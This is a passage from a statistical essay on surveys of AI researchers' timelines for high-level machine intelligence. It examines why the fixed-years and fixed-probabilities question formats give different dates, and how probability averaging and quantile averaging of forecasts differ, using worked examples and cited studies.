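This mistake could explain part of the gap at 20 and 40 years, but not at 10, because the chance of arrival during the first period is the same as the chance of arrival by its end. Yet the gap in probability at 10 years was already about half as large as the gap at 40.

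People may also pay too little attention to how long a period is. When asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, a respondent might think mainly about how hard the problem is and give nearly the same answer as for 40 years. The fixed-years curve would then be too flat. The HLMI medians show some sign of this. In the fixed-years format, the chance rises by 20 points between 10 and 20 years and by another 20 between 20 and 40, whereas the fixed-probabilities medians imply a rise of 27 points each time. But a curve flattened in this way should start too high as well as end too low, and the fixed-years curve starts low.

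Neglecting the probabilities could cause a similar problem in the fixed-probabilities format. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) asked each participant for an interval at only one level of confidence, and found that 50% intervals were about as wide as 80% intervals. ESPAI respondents see all three probabilities together, so they presumably remember to spread out their years. Even so, someone who thinks too little about the difference between 50% and 90% will name a 90% year that is too early. Like naive sampling, this would make the fixed-probabilities curve too steep without making it earlier at the low end.

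### People who think it may never happen

A person who thinks HLMI may never arrive can show this in the fixed-years format by giving low probabilities. In the fixed-probabilities format, some ESPAI respondents may have set that possibility aside and given the years they would expect if HLMI does arrive.

Let $q$ be the chance that the event never happens, and let $G(t)$ be the chance that it happens by year $t$ if it happens at all. The overall chance is then

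$$F(t) = (1-q)\,G(t).$$

A respondent who sets "never" aside reports years from $G$ in the fixed-probabilities format and probabilities from $F$ in the fixed-years format. Because $F$ is lower than $G$ by the same proportion at every horizon, this explanation predicts that the fixed-years format gives later dates throughout and that the two curves do not cross. The HLMI medians show this pattern, and they fit surprisingly well when $q$ is 35%.

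| Chance of HLMI | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the fixed-probabilities medians | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| The same, with a 35% chance of never | 15% | 33% | 50% |
| Fixed-years medians | 10% | 30% | 50% |

The trouble is that $q$ is so large. A typical AI researcher would have to believe there is a 35% chance that machines will never be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, even if science continues undisturbed. That is a lot to assume, but it isn't absurd, and the HLMI answers alone can't rule it out.

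The answers on retail salespeople are harder to reconcile with this explanation. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave a 90% chance that machines could do this job by 2073, which leaves at most a 10% chance that they never could. Setting aside a 10% chance of never would raise a 50% chance by 2043 to only about 56%, so a typical respondent's 50% date in the other format should have been only a little earlier than 2043. But about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group gave 2043 or an earlier year as their 50% date. Some of the fixed-years group may well have thought that machines would never replace salespeople, but there were too few of them to produce such a large difference.

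For subjective experience, the possibility of "never" probably matters more. In a separate question, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that it would never happen. If the researchers who named 2100 as their 90% year were assuming it would happen eventually, their overall probability by 2100 would be 81%, about halfway between 90% and the fixed-years median of 70%. The public's median chance of never was 25%, so the same correction lowers their 90% by 2075 to about 68%. That is much closer to the 60% by 2100 given by the other half of the public, who were asked about fixed years.

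A weaker version of the idea doesn't require anyone to believe in "never". Asking in what year the chance will reach 50% encourages people to picture the event happening and then work out when. Asking for the chance within 20 years leaves more room to think of ways it might not happen. If people judge an event more likely once they have pictured it, the fixed-probabilities format will give earlier dates at every probability level, even for retail salespeople. This fits the direction of the gap in ESPAI, but the survey didn't measure what respondents pictured.

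The most promising explanations for the shift in ESPAI are therefore this one and the habit of starting from zero and adjusting too little. Neither has been tested directly. One more wave of the survey could test both by reversing the order of the horizons and probabilities for some respondents and asking others, before they give any years, to describe how HLMI might fail to arrive.

### Accuracy on AI milestones

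The laboratory results give some reason to prefer the fixed-years format, particularly for the 10% and 90% dates. They give much less reason to prefer it for the 50% date, because the usual error in the fixed-probabilities format is too narrow a range, and a range can be too narrow even when its centre is accurate. In 2017, Grace and colleagues found "no clear guidance" in the literature on which format is more accurate, and averaged the two. After the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues still did not know which was better.

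AI milestones with clear outcomes could eventually show which format is more accurate. The first wave of ESPAI covered 32 of them, including folding laundry and translating languages, and the pooled forecast gave 20 of them at least an even chance of being reached within ten years. Respondents completed that survey in May and June 2016, so the ten years ended in the summer of 2026. For each milestone, a scorer could now compare each format's ten-year probability with whether it was reached.

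It is easy to misjudge which format is more accurate by looking only at the milestones that AI systems have reached. Suppose that one format gives each of ten milestones a 30% chance by 2026, the other gives each a 60% chance, and three of the ten happen. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

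| Brier score | Format giving 30% | Format giving 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the three that happened | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Average over the seven that did not | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Average over all ten | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The format with the earlier dates looks far better on the three events that happened, although the other format gave exactly the right probability for the ten as a whole. Any format that gives higher probabilities will score better on events that have already happened, however badly it does on the rest. In ESPAI this favours the fixed-probabilities format, so checking old forecasts against a list of AI's recent achievements would make that format's dates look better even if they were systematically too early.

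A proper comparison therefore has to include the milestones that AI has not reached, and it is hard to decide which those are. ESPAI asks what a lab could do, not what one has done, so a task that no lab has attempted might already be feasible. The 2023 wave avoided this decision by keeping every task from 2016, whether or not its researchers would have judged it already feasible.

The fixed-probabilities group also gave no ten-year probabilities, so a scorer would have to read them off fitted curves. The scorer could instead take every milestone for which the group's 50% year has passed and check whether about half have happened. This selects milestones by their forecasts rather than their outcomes, so it doesn't favour either format the way a list of successes does. But it leaves out milestones with later dates and tests only one format.

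Small samples also limit the 2016 data. Some milestones had as few as 24 respondents, or about 12 in each format. The 2023 wave collected around 250 forecasts for each of its 39 tasks, which is enough for a much better comparison, but its ten-year horizon doesn't end until 2033.

Even a complete score would be less informative than the number of milestones suggests, because the milestones all depend on the general pace of AI research. If progress between 2016 and 2026 was faster than most researchers had reason to expect, many milestones arrived early, and the format with earlier dates will score well on nearly all of them through the same piece of luck. Revisions to the HLMI date can overstate a format's accuracy in the same way. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance at about 2040 and the fixed-years group at about 2057. The pooled date from the December 2024 wave was 2042,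 which shows only that opinion moved toward the fixed-probabilities group's date, not that the date was right.

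## How do the two averages of the same forecasts differ?

The choice of average moved the two Mars forecasters' pooled 50% date by only four years, but the difference can be much larger. Suppose an early forecaster puts the 50% date for some event 10 years away and a late forecaster puts it 50 years away. If both have curves of a common shape, quantile averaging gives a pooled 50% date 30 years away, while probability averaging gives one about 20 years away. The two pooled curves still have the same mean date.

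### The two formulas

Write $F_i(t)$ for forecaster $i$'s probability by year $t$, and $Q_i(p)$ for her year at probability $p$. With $n$ forecasters, probability averaging gives

$$F_V(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t).$$

Quantile averaging gives

$$Q_H(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(p).$$

The letters $V$ and $H$ stand for vertical and horizontal. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023), a review written for epidemic forecasters, points out that under quantile averaging the pooled 50% date is the mean of the forecasters' own 50% dates. Under probability averaging, it is the year in which the mean probability reaches 50%. Most forecasters will be above or below 50% in that year, so the date depends on the shape of everyone's curve as well as on everyone's median.

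### Two forecasters worked through

Both forecasters think that the event is equally likely to happen in any coming year, so long as it hasn't happened yet. The waiting time then has what statisticians call an exponential distribution. For the early forecaster, the chance that the event is still to come halves every 10 years, and for the late forecaster it halves every 50 years:

$$F_1(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/10}, \qquad F_2(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/50}.$$

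Here $t$ counts years from now. The exponential is one of the rare distributions with a simple formula for its quantiles, as *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) notes. Solving each equation for the year gives

$$Q_1(p) = 10\,\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}, \qquad Q_2(p) = 50\,\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

The two formulas differ only in the number at the front, so averaging them gives the same formula with 30 at the front. Quantile averaging therefore produces another exponential distribution, with a median of 30 years.

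Probability averaging gives

$$F_V(t) = 1 - \frac{2^{-t/10} + 2^{-t/50}}{2},$$

which isn't exponential. The pooled chance of the event in the coming year starts at about 4%, midway between the two forecasters' rates. As the years pass without the event, the late forecaster looks more and more likely to have been right, and the yearly chance sinks towards her 1.4%. To find the 50% date we have to solve the equation numerically. The answer is 20.3 years, when the early forecaster's probability is 75.5% and the late forecaster's is 24.5%.

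| Years from now | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 1.5 | 10 | 33.2 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Late forecaster | 7.6 | 50 | 166.1 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Quantile averaging | 4.6 | 30 | 99.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Probability averaging | 2.6 | 20.3 | 116.2 | 43.3 | 59.5 |

Probability averaging gives the earlier date at 10% and 50% and the later date at 90%. The pooled curves cross at 82%, about 73 years from now. So neither rule always gives the earlier date, even for a single pair of forecasters.

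### Why the means agree

The matching means in the table are no accident. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, report that the two pools always have the same mean. A picture makes this fairly obvious. For a waiting time, the mean equals the area between the cumulative curve and the 100% line above it. We can measure that area by cutting it into vertical strips, one for each year, or into horizontal strips, one for each probability:

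$$\text{mean} = \int_0^\infty \bigl(1 - F(t)\bigr)\,dt = \int_0^1 Q(p)\,dp.$$

Probability averaging takes the mean of the forecasters' heights in each vertical strip, and quantile averaging takes the mean of their lengths in each horizontal strip. Both methods give a pooled area equal to the mean of the forecasters' areas, here the mean of 14.4 and 72.1.

This only helps if everyone has a finite mean. A forecaster who gives any chance to the event never happening has an infinite area above her curve, so both pooled means are infinite too. The pooled 50% dates can still differ greatly. Suppose one forecaster in a hundred gives "never" a 60% chance. She has no 50% year, so the quantile average has none either, however soon the other 99 expect the event. If the analyst records her missing year as 100 million years from now, as the ESPAI researchers did with answers of "never", the mean 50%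 date moves about a million years later. Under probability averaging, her forecast adds 0.6 percentage points to the pooled chance of "never" and hardly moves the 50% date.

### Why the medians part

Both averages give the same mean date when every forecaster's mean is finite, but they can give different 50% dates, which are what surveys usually report. The 50% date responds differently from the mean to a long right tail, meaning a modest chance of very late dates. Moving a 10% chance from year 150 to year 300 raises the mean by 15 years but doesn't change the 50% date, because the 50% date depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it.

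Both averages have a mean of 43.3 years, but their medians differ. Quantile averaging keeps the exponential shape here, so its median is 69% of the mean, as in any exponential distribution. Probability averaging produces a more skewed curve, with more probability in the first few years and more beyond a century. A few very late dates can offset many early ones in the mean but not in the median, so the median falls to 47% of the mean.

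The forecasters' own curves show the same thing in year 30, which is 20 years after the early forecaster's 50% date and 20 years before the late forecaster's. By then the early forecaster's steep curve is 37.5 points above 50%, while the late forecaster's shallow curve is only 16 points below it. This makes the mean probability 61%, so the pooled 50% date must come before year 30. The two Mars forecasters differed in the same way. In 2066, 20 years from each of their medians, one gave a probability of 80% and the other 30%.

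Probability averaging brings the date forward because the early forecaster is also the more certain one. This is a natural pattern for waiting times, because nobody can forecast a date before today, so a person who expects an event soon has little room to spread probability over earlier dates. But the pattern doesn't always hold. Suppose an unsure forecaster has a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 20 years, and a confident one has a bell curve centred on 2090 with a standard deviation of 5. Quantile averaging then gives a 50% date of 2070, while probability averaging gives a later one, 2082.

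One forecaster who differs greatly from the rest can separate the medians of the two averages, even when no single forecast has a long tail. Take three forecasters whose bell curves have a standard deviation of 5 years and centres at 2040, 2045 and 2100. The quantile average has its 50% date at about 2062. Probability averaging gives 2046, close to the two who agree, because the third forecaster assigns almost no probability to dates that early, and would still do so if her curve were centred even later. The medians coincide only in simpler cases. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, show that when two forecasts have the same width and the same symmetric, single-peaked shape, both averages are symmetric about the same mean, so both 50% dates fall midway between the forecasts' centres.

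### Disagreement as extra spread

Lichtendahl and colleagues also found that the quantile average has the lower variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean and the square of the standard deviation. The reason is easier to see if we imagine drawing dates at random from each pooled curve.

Drawing a date from the averaged probabilities is equivalent to picking a forecaster at random and then drawing a date from her curve. Some draws come from the early forecaster and some from the late one, so the dates vary partly because each forecaster is unsure and partly because the forecasters disagree.

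Under quantile averaging, one draws a date by picking a probability at random, say 73%, finding the year in which each forecaster's curve reaches that probability, and taking the mean of those years. Every forecaster contributes to every draw, so early and late opinions cancel each time and their disagreement adds no variation between draws.

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves the result in two steps, which together give

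$$\text{Var}(V) = \text{mean of variances} + \text{variance of means} \;\ge\; \text{mean of variances} \;\ge\; \text{Var}(H).$$

The variance of the means measures how much the forecasts disagree about where the date lies, and only probability averaging includes it. The last inequality holds because the variance of an average of uncertain quantities cannot exceed the average of their variances, even when they all rise and fall together. The two sides are equal only if the forecasts have the same spread and shape.

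For the exponential forecasters, probability averaging gives a variance of 3,538.3, which is the sum of the mean of the variances (2,705.8) and the variance of the means (832.5). Quantile averaging gives a variance of 1,873.2. Half of the difference comes from the forecasters' different means and half from their different spreads. This even split is specific to exponential distributions, in which the standard deviation equals the mean.

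When all the forecasts belong to one location-scale family, such as the bell curves, whose members differ only in position and width, the standard deviation of the quantile average is the mean of the individual standard deviations. Its variance is the mean of the individual variances only if those variances are equal. The summary table by Howerton and colleagues wrongly gives the mean of the variances for all such forecasts. In their own example, pooling bell curves with standard deviations of 10 and 5 gives a standard deviation of 7.5 and hence a variance of 56.25, whereas the mean of the two variances is 62.5.

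Cooke points out that the spread of the quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasts are. Suppose two people's forecasts are bell curves with a standard deviation of 5 years, one centred on 2040 and the other on 2140. Quantile averaging gives a bell curve with the same standard deviation centred on 2090, so it concentrates probability around a date that both forecasters consider practically impossible. If the later forecast were centred on 2060 instead, the quantile average would be centred on 2050 and be just as narrow. For the original forecasts, probability averaging gives two humps, at 2040 and 2140, with a standard deviation of about 50 years and almost no probability near 2090.

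Whether that objection is decisive depends on what the disagreement between the forecasts means. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, interpret probability averaging as treating the forecasts as rivals, each with some chance of being the true one. If one of two forecasters is right and we don't know which, the combined forecast should have two humps. They interpret quantile averaging as treating the forecasts as noisy estimates of a single true distribution. Similarly, thermometer readings of 18 and 22 degrees suggest that a room is at about 20, not that it is at either 18 or 22. Noise may be a good explanation when forecasts are a few years apart, but it is a strained one when they are a century apart.

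### The middle forecaster

Under certain conditions, the choice of direction does not affect median pooling, because medians of probabilities and medians of quantiles give the same pooled curve. Adamczewski thought this equivalence was "probably a theorem", and Hora, Fransen and colleagues had already shown it in 2013 in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*. For continuous forecasts, Taylor and Meng state the condition as an odd number of forecasters.

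The equivalence follows from the rule linking the two formats. For each of five forecasters, and for any year $t$ and probability $p$, $F_i(t) \ge p$ exactly when $Q_i(p) \le t$.

1. The middle probability at year $t$ is at least $p$ exactly when at least three of the five forecasters give a probability of at least $p$ by that year.
2. By the rule, those same forecasters have a year for $p$ that is no later than $t$.
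3. At least three of the five years are no later than $t$ exactly when the middle year is no later than $t$.

So, for any odd number of forecasters,

$$\operatorname{median}_i F_i(t) \ge p \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \operatorname{median}_i Q_i(p) \le t.$$

The curve of median probabilities therefore first reaches $p$ in the median year, so the two curves are the same. The argument works because a median depends only on how many people fall on each side of a value, and the people whose forecasts reach $p$ by a given year are the same people who give a probability of at least $p$ for that year. A mean also depends on how far people are from that value, and a given distance in years doesn't correspond to any fixed distance in probability.

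We can check this by adding a third forecaster to the two exponential ones. This forecaster is certain that the event will happen between 25 and 35 years from now and thinks every moment in that decade is equally likely.

| Question | Early | Late | Confident | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by year 20 | 75% | 24% | 0% | 24% |
| Probability by year 30 | 88% | 34% | 50% | 50% |
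| Probability by year 40 | 94% | 43% | 100% | 94% |
| Year for 24% | 4 | 20 | 27 | 20 |
| Year for 50% | 10 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Year for 94% | 40 | 200 | 34 | 40 |

In both halves of the table, the pooled curve is at 24% in year 20, 50% in year 30 and 94% in year 40. It follows the late forecaster at first, then the confident one and finally the early one. No single forecaster gave the whole curve, so "the median expert" who holds it may not exist.

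With an even number of forecasters there are two middle values, and Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger (2023), in *Wasserstein medians*, treat everything between them as a median. The usual convention is to take the midpoint, but this is an average, so the result again depends on the direction of averaging. For the original two forecasters, the midpoint is the mean, so "median pooling" gives 20.3 years vertically and 30 years horizontally. Always taking the lower of the two middle probabilities and the later of the two middle years restores the equivalence. In a survey with hundreds of respondents, the two middle values are usually so close together that the convention hardly matters.

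Medians are also hard to distort. Carlier and colleagues show that someone would have to corrupt at least half of the forecasts to move the median curve arbitrarily far. But median pooling loses the guarantee about the mean. In the three-person example, if the late forecaster's median were 500 years instead of 50, the average of the three means would be much higher, but the pooled 50% date would still be 30 years away.

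### Averaging at an angle

Vertical and horizontal are only two of the directions in which one can average. Taylor and Meng propose a family of methods between them, which they call angular combining. They draw a sloping line across the graph, falling from left to right, and mark the point where it crosses each forecaster's curve. The average of those points, in both years and probability, is a point on the pooled curve. Sliding the line across the graph without changing its slope traces out the rest. If the line crosses forecaster $i$'s curve at year $x_i$, the pooled curve satisfies

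$$F_\theta\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(x_i),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the line and the horizontal. An angle of 0° gives quantile averaging and 90° gives probability averaging.

On a graph where a century is as wide as the probability scale is tall, a line sloping down at 45° falls by one percentage point a year. For the exponential forecasters, one such line crosses the early forecaster's curve at 13.6 years and 61%, and the late forecaster's at 35.6 years and 39%. The midpoint of those two points is 24.6 years and 50%, so averaging along this line gives a pooled 50% date between the 20.3 years from probability averaging and the 30 years from quantile averaging.

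The date a given angle produces depends on the scale of the graph. If the same width covered two centuries, a 45° line would pick out different points and give a different date. Taylor and Meng deal with this by rescaling the horizontal axis to a standard length, and they choose the angle that would have scored best on past forecasts. Nobody could choose the angle that way for HLMI, because it has no past outcomes to score forecasts against.

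Every angle gives the same mean, and every angle short of the vertical gives a lower variance than probability averaging. Taylor and Meng prove that the variance rises steadily with the angle, but only for forecasts of equal width and the same symmetric, single-peaked shape, so their proof does not cover the exponential pair. The shape of the pool can change suddenly with the angle. In their example with two bell curves, the pool keeps a single hump until the angle passes about 85°, so a nearly vertical average can still hide the disagreement that a fully vertical one would show. For an odd number of forecasters, the median curve is the same at every angle.

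A later extension lets the slope of the averaging lines change along the curve. In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng average along lines that fan out from a few fixed points, so the method can be nearly horizontal in the tails and vertical in the middle, or the reverse. The result need not lie between the two ordinary averages. With suitable fixed points, averaging horizontally in the tails and vertically in the middle can produce a narrower curve than quantile averaging, and the opposite arrangement can produce a wider one than probability averaging.

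## Why does each format suit one average, and should that decide which is used?

If every forecaster gives a probability for 2046, an analyst can average the probabilities directly, and if every forecaster names a year for 50%, the analyst can average the years. Averaging years in the first case, or probabilities in the second, requires a full probability curve for each person. This convenience explains much of what surveyors do, but it is a poor reason for choosing an average. The forecasters' degree of overconfidence matters more, and by that criterion each format may even be better suited to the less convenient average.

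### Filling in the gaps

The analyst can average the two Mars forecasters' fixed-years answers without drawing a curve for either of them, then find the 50% date by drawing one line between the last two pooled points. In the fixed-probabilities format, the 50% date is the mean of the forecasters' two 50% years, so the analyst doesn't need to draw a line.

Now suppose the analyst has each forecaster's years for 10%, 50% and 90% but wants to average probabilities. Neither forecaster gave a probability for 2066, so the analyst draws straight lines between their answers to estimate one. This gives 70% for the first forecaster and 30% for the second, so the pooled 50% date is 2066, the same as under quantile averaging. But the first forecaster's real curve passes through 80% in 2066, and including that point moves the pooled 50% date to about 2062. The two averages therefore differ by about four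 years, which the analyst could not have learned from the three answers each forecaster gave.

Analysts of ESPAI have to fill gaps like this for every respondent. Adamczewski treats this fitting as a separate step from pooling, with its own judgements to make.

Cooke observes that people often average quantiles to summarise answers without adding assumptions, although he knows of no guidance that recommends it. Quantile averaging avoids assumptions about the shape of each person's curve, but it averages away disagreement between forecasters as if it were noise, which is also an assumption and often a bigger one.

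In *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), a paper on combining forecasts in economics, the form of the combination depends on whether each forecast comes as a cumulative distribution $F$, a density or a quantile function $Q$. For complete curves this is only a matter of notation, because $Q$ can be worked out from $F$, but it becomes a constraint when each person has given only three points.

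### Remote years

Each format has a weakness, even when paired with the average that suits it. Asking for probabilities by given years suits the mean because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so in a survey of 100 people no single respondent can move the mean probability for any year by more than one percentage point. But, as with FAOL, we then know the pooled curve only at the years in the question, and the 50% date may be later than the last of them.

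Years have no upper limit, so a few very late answers can dominate their mean. The effect is easy to see in Müller and Bostrom's older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013, they invited about 550 people from four groups and received 170 responses. They also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", but their definition was less demanding than ESPAI's, requiring only that a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. For each probability, respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never".

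| Probability | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation (years) | "Never" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 59 | 2 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 153 | 7 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 396 | 28 |

At 50%, the mean is 41 years later than the median. Müller and Bostrom explain that answers can be very late but not very early, since nobody can name a year in the past. If 163 people named a year for 50%, one of them could have moved the mean by 18 years by choosing 5000 instead of 2040.

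Dates far in the future can also change the order of the groups. The median 50% date was 2048 among participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and 2050 among the most-cited AI authors. The means put the conference participants later, at 2092 compared with 2072. Those groups had only 43 and 29 respondents, so one or two people could account for the reversal.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of both the medians and the means. They had little choice for the means, but they could have counted "never" as a very late answer in the medians. This would hardly matter for the 50% date. But "never" made up a sixth of the responses for the 90% date, so including those responses would move the median from about the 71st earliest answer to about the 85th, which would probably be later than 2075.

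Leaving people out also means that the three pooled dates describe different groups, with more of the doubtful people missing at each higher probability. If everyone who didn't tick "never" named a year, 168 people contributed to the 10% date, 163 to the 50% date and 142 to the 90% date.

Remote answers are common outside AI as well. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined decades of expert forecasts in several fields and found that the errors in single-number estimates have very fat tails, meaning that enormous errors occur often enough that the mean may never settle as more experts are added. He recommends asking experts for distributions and averaging those.

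This matters for quantile averaging because its 50% date is the mean of everyone's 50% dates. Cooke had earlier compared errors, measured as multiples of the true value. The mean error was 1,472 when he averaged the experts' medians and 3.8 when he averaged their distributions and took the median of the result. The geometric means, which give huge misses far less weight, were 0.63 and 0.43 respectively. So averaging the medians usually did only moderately worse, and a few very large misses must account for most of the difference between 1,472 and 3.8.

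A surveyor can avoid most of this trouble by taking the median year, which is just as convenient as the mean. Müller and Bostrom reported medians as their main result. Median pooling also works on fixed-years answers without converting them.

### Four combinations in practice

In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks economists to spread 100% over fixed ranges of inflation or growth, called bins, and averages the probabilities in each bin. This is much like the fixed-years format, with rates of inflation or growth in place of years. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combines forecasts of the epidemic in the United States, collects quantiles and pools them as quantiles, which is likewise the convenient method for its format.

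Cooke's Classical Model, a method for combining expert judgements on risks, uses the average that is less convenient for its format. Experts usually give their 5%, 50% and 95% values for each quantity, but the analyst averages their distributions rather than the values themselves, as TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Averaging quantiles* explains. The analyst first gives each expert the least informative distribution that fits the three values, which in the simplest case means drawing straight lines between them on the cumulative graph. The analyst then gives more weight to experts who did better on questions with known answers.

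The remaining combination appears in a test of quantile averaging on the Philadelphia bins.

| | Probabilities averaged | Quantiles averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters give probabilities for fixed values | Survey of Professional Forecasters | Test by Lichtendahl and colleagues |
| Forecasters give values for fixed probabilities | Cooke's Classical Model | COVID-19 Forecast Hub |

Both formats have been used with both averages, so the format doesn't force the choice of average. Probability averaging is the usual choice across fields, according to Taylor and Meng, but the two tests that compared the averages on real outcomes reached opposite conclusions.

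Lichtendahl and colleagues compared the two averages on growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging outperformed probability averaging, even though the survey's format suited probability averaging. This held both where the averaged probabilities were overconfident and where they were underconfident.

Cooke used 49 studies conducted since 2006, in which 530 experts assessed 580 quantities with known true values. For each study, he tested whether the true values fell above and below the pooled quantiles about as often as they should. He rejected a pool if a well-calibrated forecast would have had less than a 5% chance of doing at least as badly.

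| | Probability averaging | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Studies rejected at the 5% level | 2 of 49 | 28 of 49 |
| Studies rejected at the 0.1% level | 1 of 49 | 15 of 49 |
| Mean information score | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| Mean combined score | 0.15 | 0.14 |

These results count strongly against quantile averaging. Each study had only about a dozen questions with known answers, so a pool had to be badly calibrated to fail. Quantile averaging compares better in the other two rows. The information score rises as a forecast becomes more concentrated, and the combined score multiplies information by statistical accuracy. The two averages have almost equal combined scores. The Classical Model's performance weights scored far higher, at 0.55, although Cooke calculated that score on the same questions used to set the weights.

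### Too wide or too narrow

A simple model shows how quantile averaging can work best in one setting and fail in another. Suppose each member of a large group forecasts a date with a bell curve. They rely on much the same evidence, so they all share an error, which has a standard deviation of 5 years. Each member also makes a personal error, with a standard deviation of 3 years.

Pooling cancels the personal errors but not the shared one, so the pooled curve should have a standard deviation of 5 years. If each member's own curve has a standard deviation of $s$, quantile averaging gives the pool a standard deviation of $s$ as well. Probability averaging adds the disagreement between members and gives

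$$\sqrt{s^2 + 3^2}.$$

A member with the right amount of confidence would allow for both kinds of error and give a curve with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5^2 + 3^2}$, or 5.8 years.

| Each member's standard deviation | Pool from quantile averaging | Pool from probability averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 (well calibrated) | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.6 |

When the members are well calibrated, both pools are wider than the correct 5 years, and probability averaging is further off. This fits a general theorem that Gneiting and Ranjan proved in 2013. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) recounts their result that averaging the probabilities of two calibrated forecasts gives a forecast that is too spread out. In the model, quantile averaging gets the spread exactly right when members are slightly overconfident, and probability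 averaging does so when they are clearly overconfident. If members are even more overconfident, both pools are too narrow, but probability averaging comes closer to the right width.

Cooke's experts seem to belong near the bottom of the table, since only 140 of the 530, or 26%, would have passed his test individually. Quantile averaging keeps narrow forecasts narrow, which helps explain why its pools often failed too.

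The model also explains half of the result from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Where the averaged probabilities were underconfident, their distribution was too wide, so quantile averaging should do better because it gives a narrower one. Where they were overconfident, the narrower distribution should have done worse, but it still did better. Lichtendahl and colleagues suggest that the shape of the averaged curve can make up for its narrowness. The choice of measure may also matter, since Cooke's rejection test does not reward concentrated forecasts, and his combined score, which does, shows how much this can change the ranking.

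This makes the argument from convenience look rather weak for surveys about AI. In most of the laboratory experiments, people were more overconfident when they named the values themselves, as fixed-probabilities respondents do. Averaging years, which is convenient for their answers, adds no width to the pooled forecast, while averaging probabilities, which is convenient for fixed-years answers, does. If AI researchers behave like the people in the experiments, an analyst who cares about the spread of the pooled forecast has more reason to average probabilities after a fixed-probabilities question than after a fixed-years one.

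It is hard to say how much more without knowing the outcomes. Cooke looked for features of a study that would predict whether quantile averaging would fail, and found only weak relationships. A study on oil and a study on earnings both had experts whose 90% ranges didn't overlap. Quantile averaging passed the test comfortably in the earnings study, but in the oil study a well-calibrated forecast would have had less than one chance in a billion of doing as badly as it did. The results differed because of where the true values fell, which nobody could have known beforehand.

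An analyst who has a record of outcomes, which doesn't exist for HLMI, can do better than either plain average. Some of the methods reviewed in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* average the probabilities and then transform the pooled curve, which can correct its spread.

Cooke does recommend quantile averaging for one purpose, interpolating between different quantities. Suppose experts have given distributions for how far a plume of pollution spreads sideways at 10 km and 20 km downwind, and an analyst needs one for 15 km. The spread grows with distance, and the uncertainty about it normally does too, so the distribution for 15 km should lie between the other two. Averaging the probabilities can give a distribution wider than the one for 20 km, while averaging the quantiles gives a reasonable result. Respondents to an AI survey, however, are all forecasting the same quantity.

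### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a more recent survey of AI experts, mixes the formats and the pooling rules. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and asks new questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves, in which 339 experts took part.

Some questions use the fixed-years format, asking for the probability that an event, such as AI helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, will happen by given dates. Others name a date and ask for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles of some quantity, so the probabilities are fixed but the answers aren't years. For both types, the headline figure is the median expert's answer. When respondents divide 100% among several scenarios, Murphy and colleagues report means instead, because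 the medians for the scenarios may not add up to 100%.

They also build a pooled distribution to show the full range of opinion. For each respondent, they fit a standard curve to the three quantiles, using a beta distribution if the quantity has limits at both ends and a gamma distribution if it has only one. They then average these distributions, giving some respondents more weight so that the panel better reflects the experts they set out to sample. Like the Classical Model, this method combines quantile questions with probability averaging, but its weights don't depend on past accuracy.

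For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the experts' median answers for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 9%, 18% and 28%. The middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. This range is about 1.4 times as wide as the 9% to 28% range from the same answers, mainly because it includes the disagreement between experts as well as their own uncertainty. Across all the questions that asked for quantiles, disagreement accounted for 51% of the total variation.

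Murphy and colleagues warn that this pool isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts, since averaging the distributions of well-calibrated forecasters can produce a miscalibrated one. They also had to extend each curve below the 25% quantile and above the 75% quantile, so the tails of the pool are less reliable. Their use of the pool still seems sensible, because they want to show how much experts differ and quantile averaging would hide those differences.

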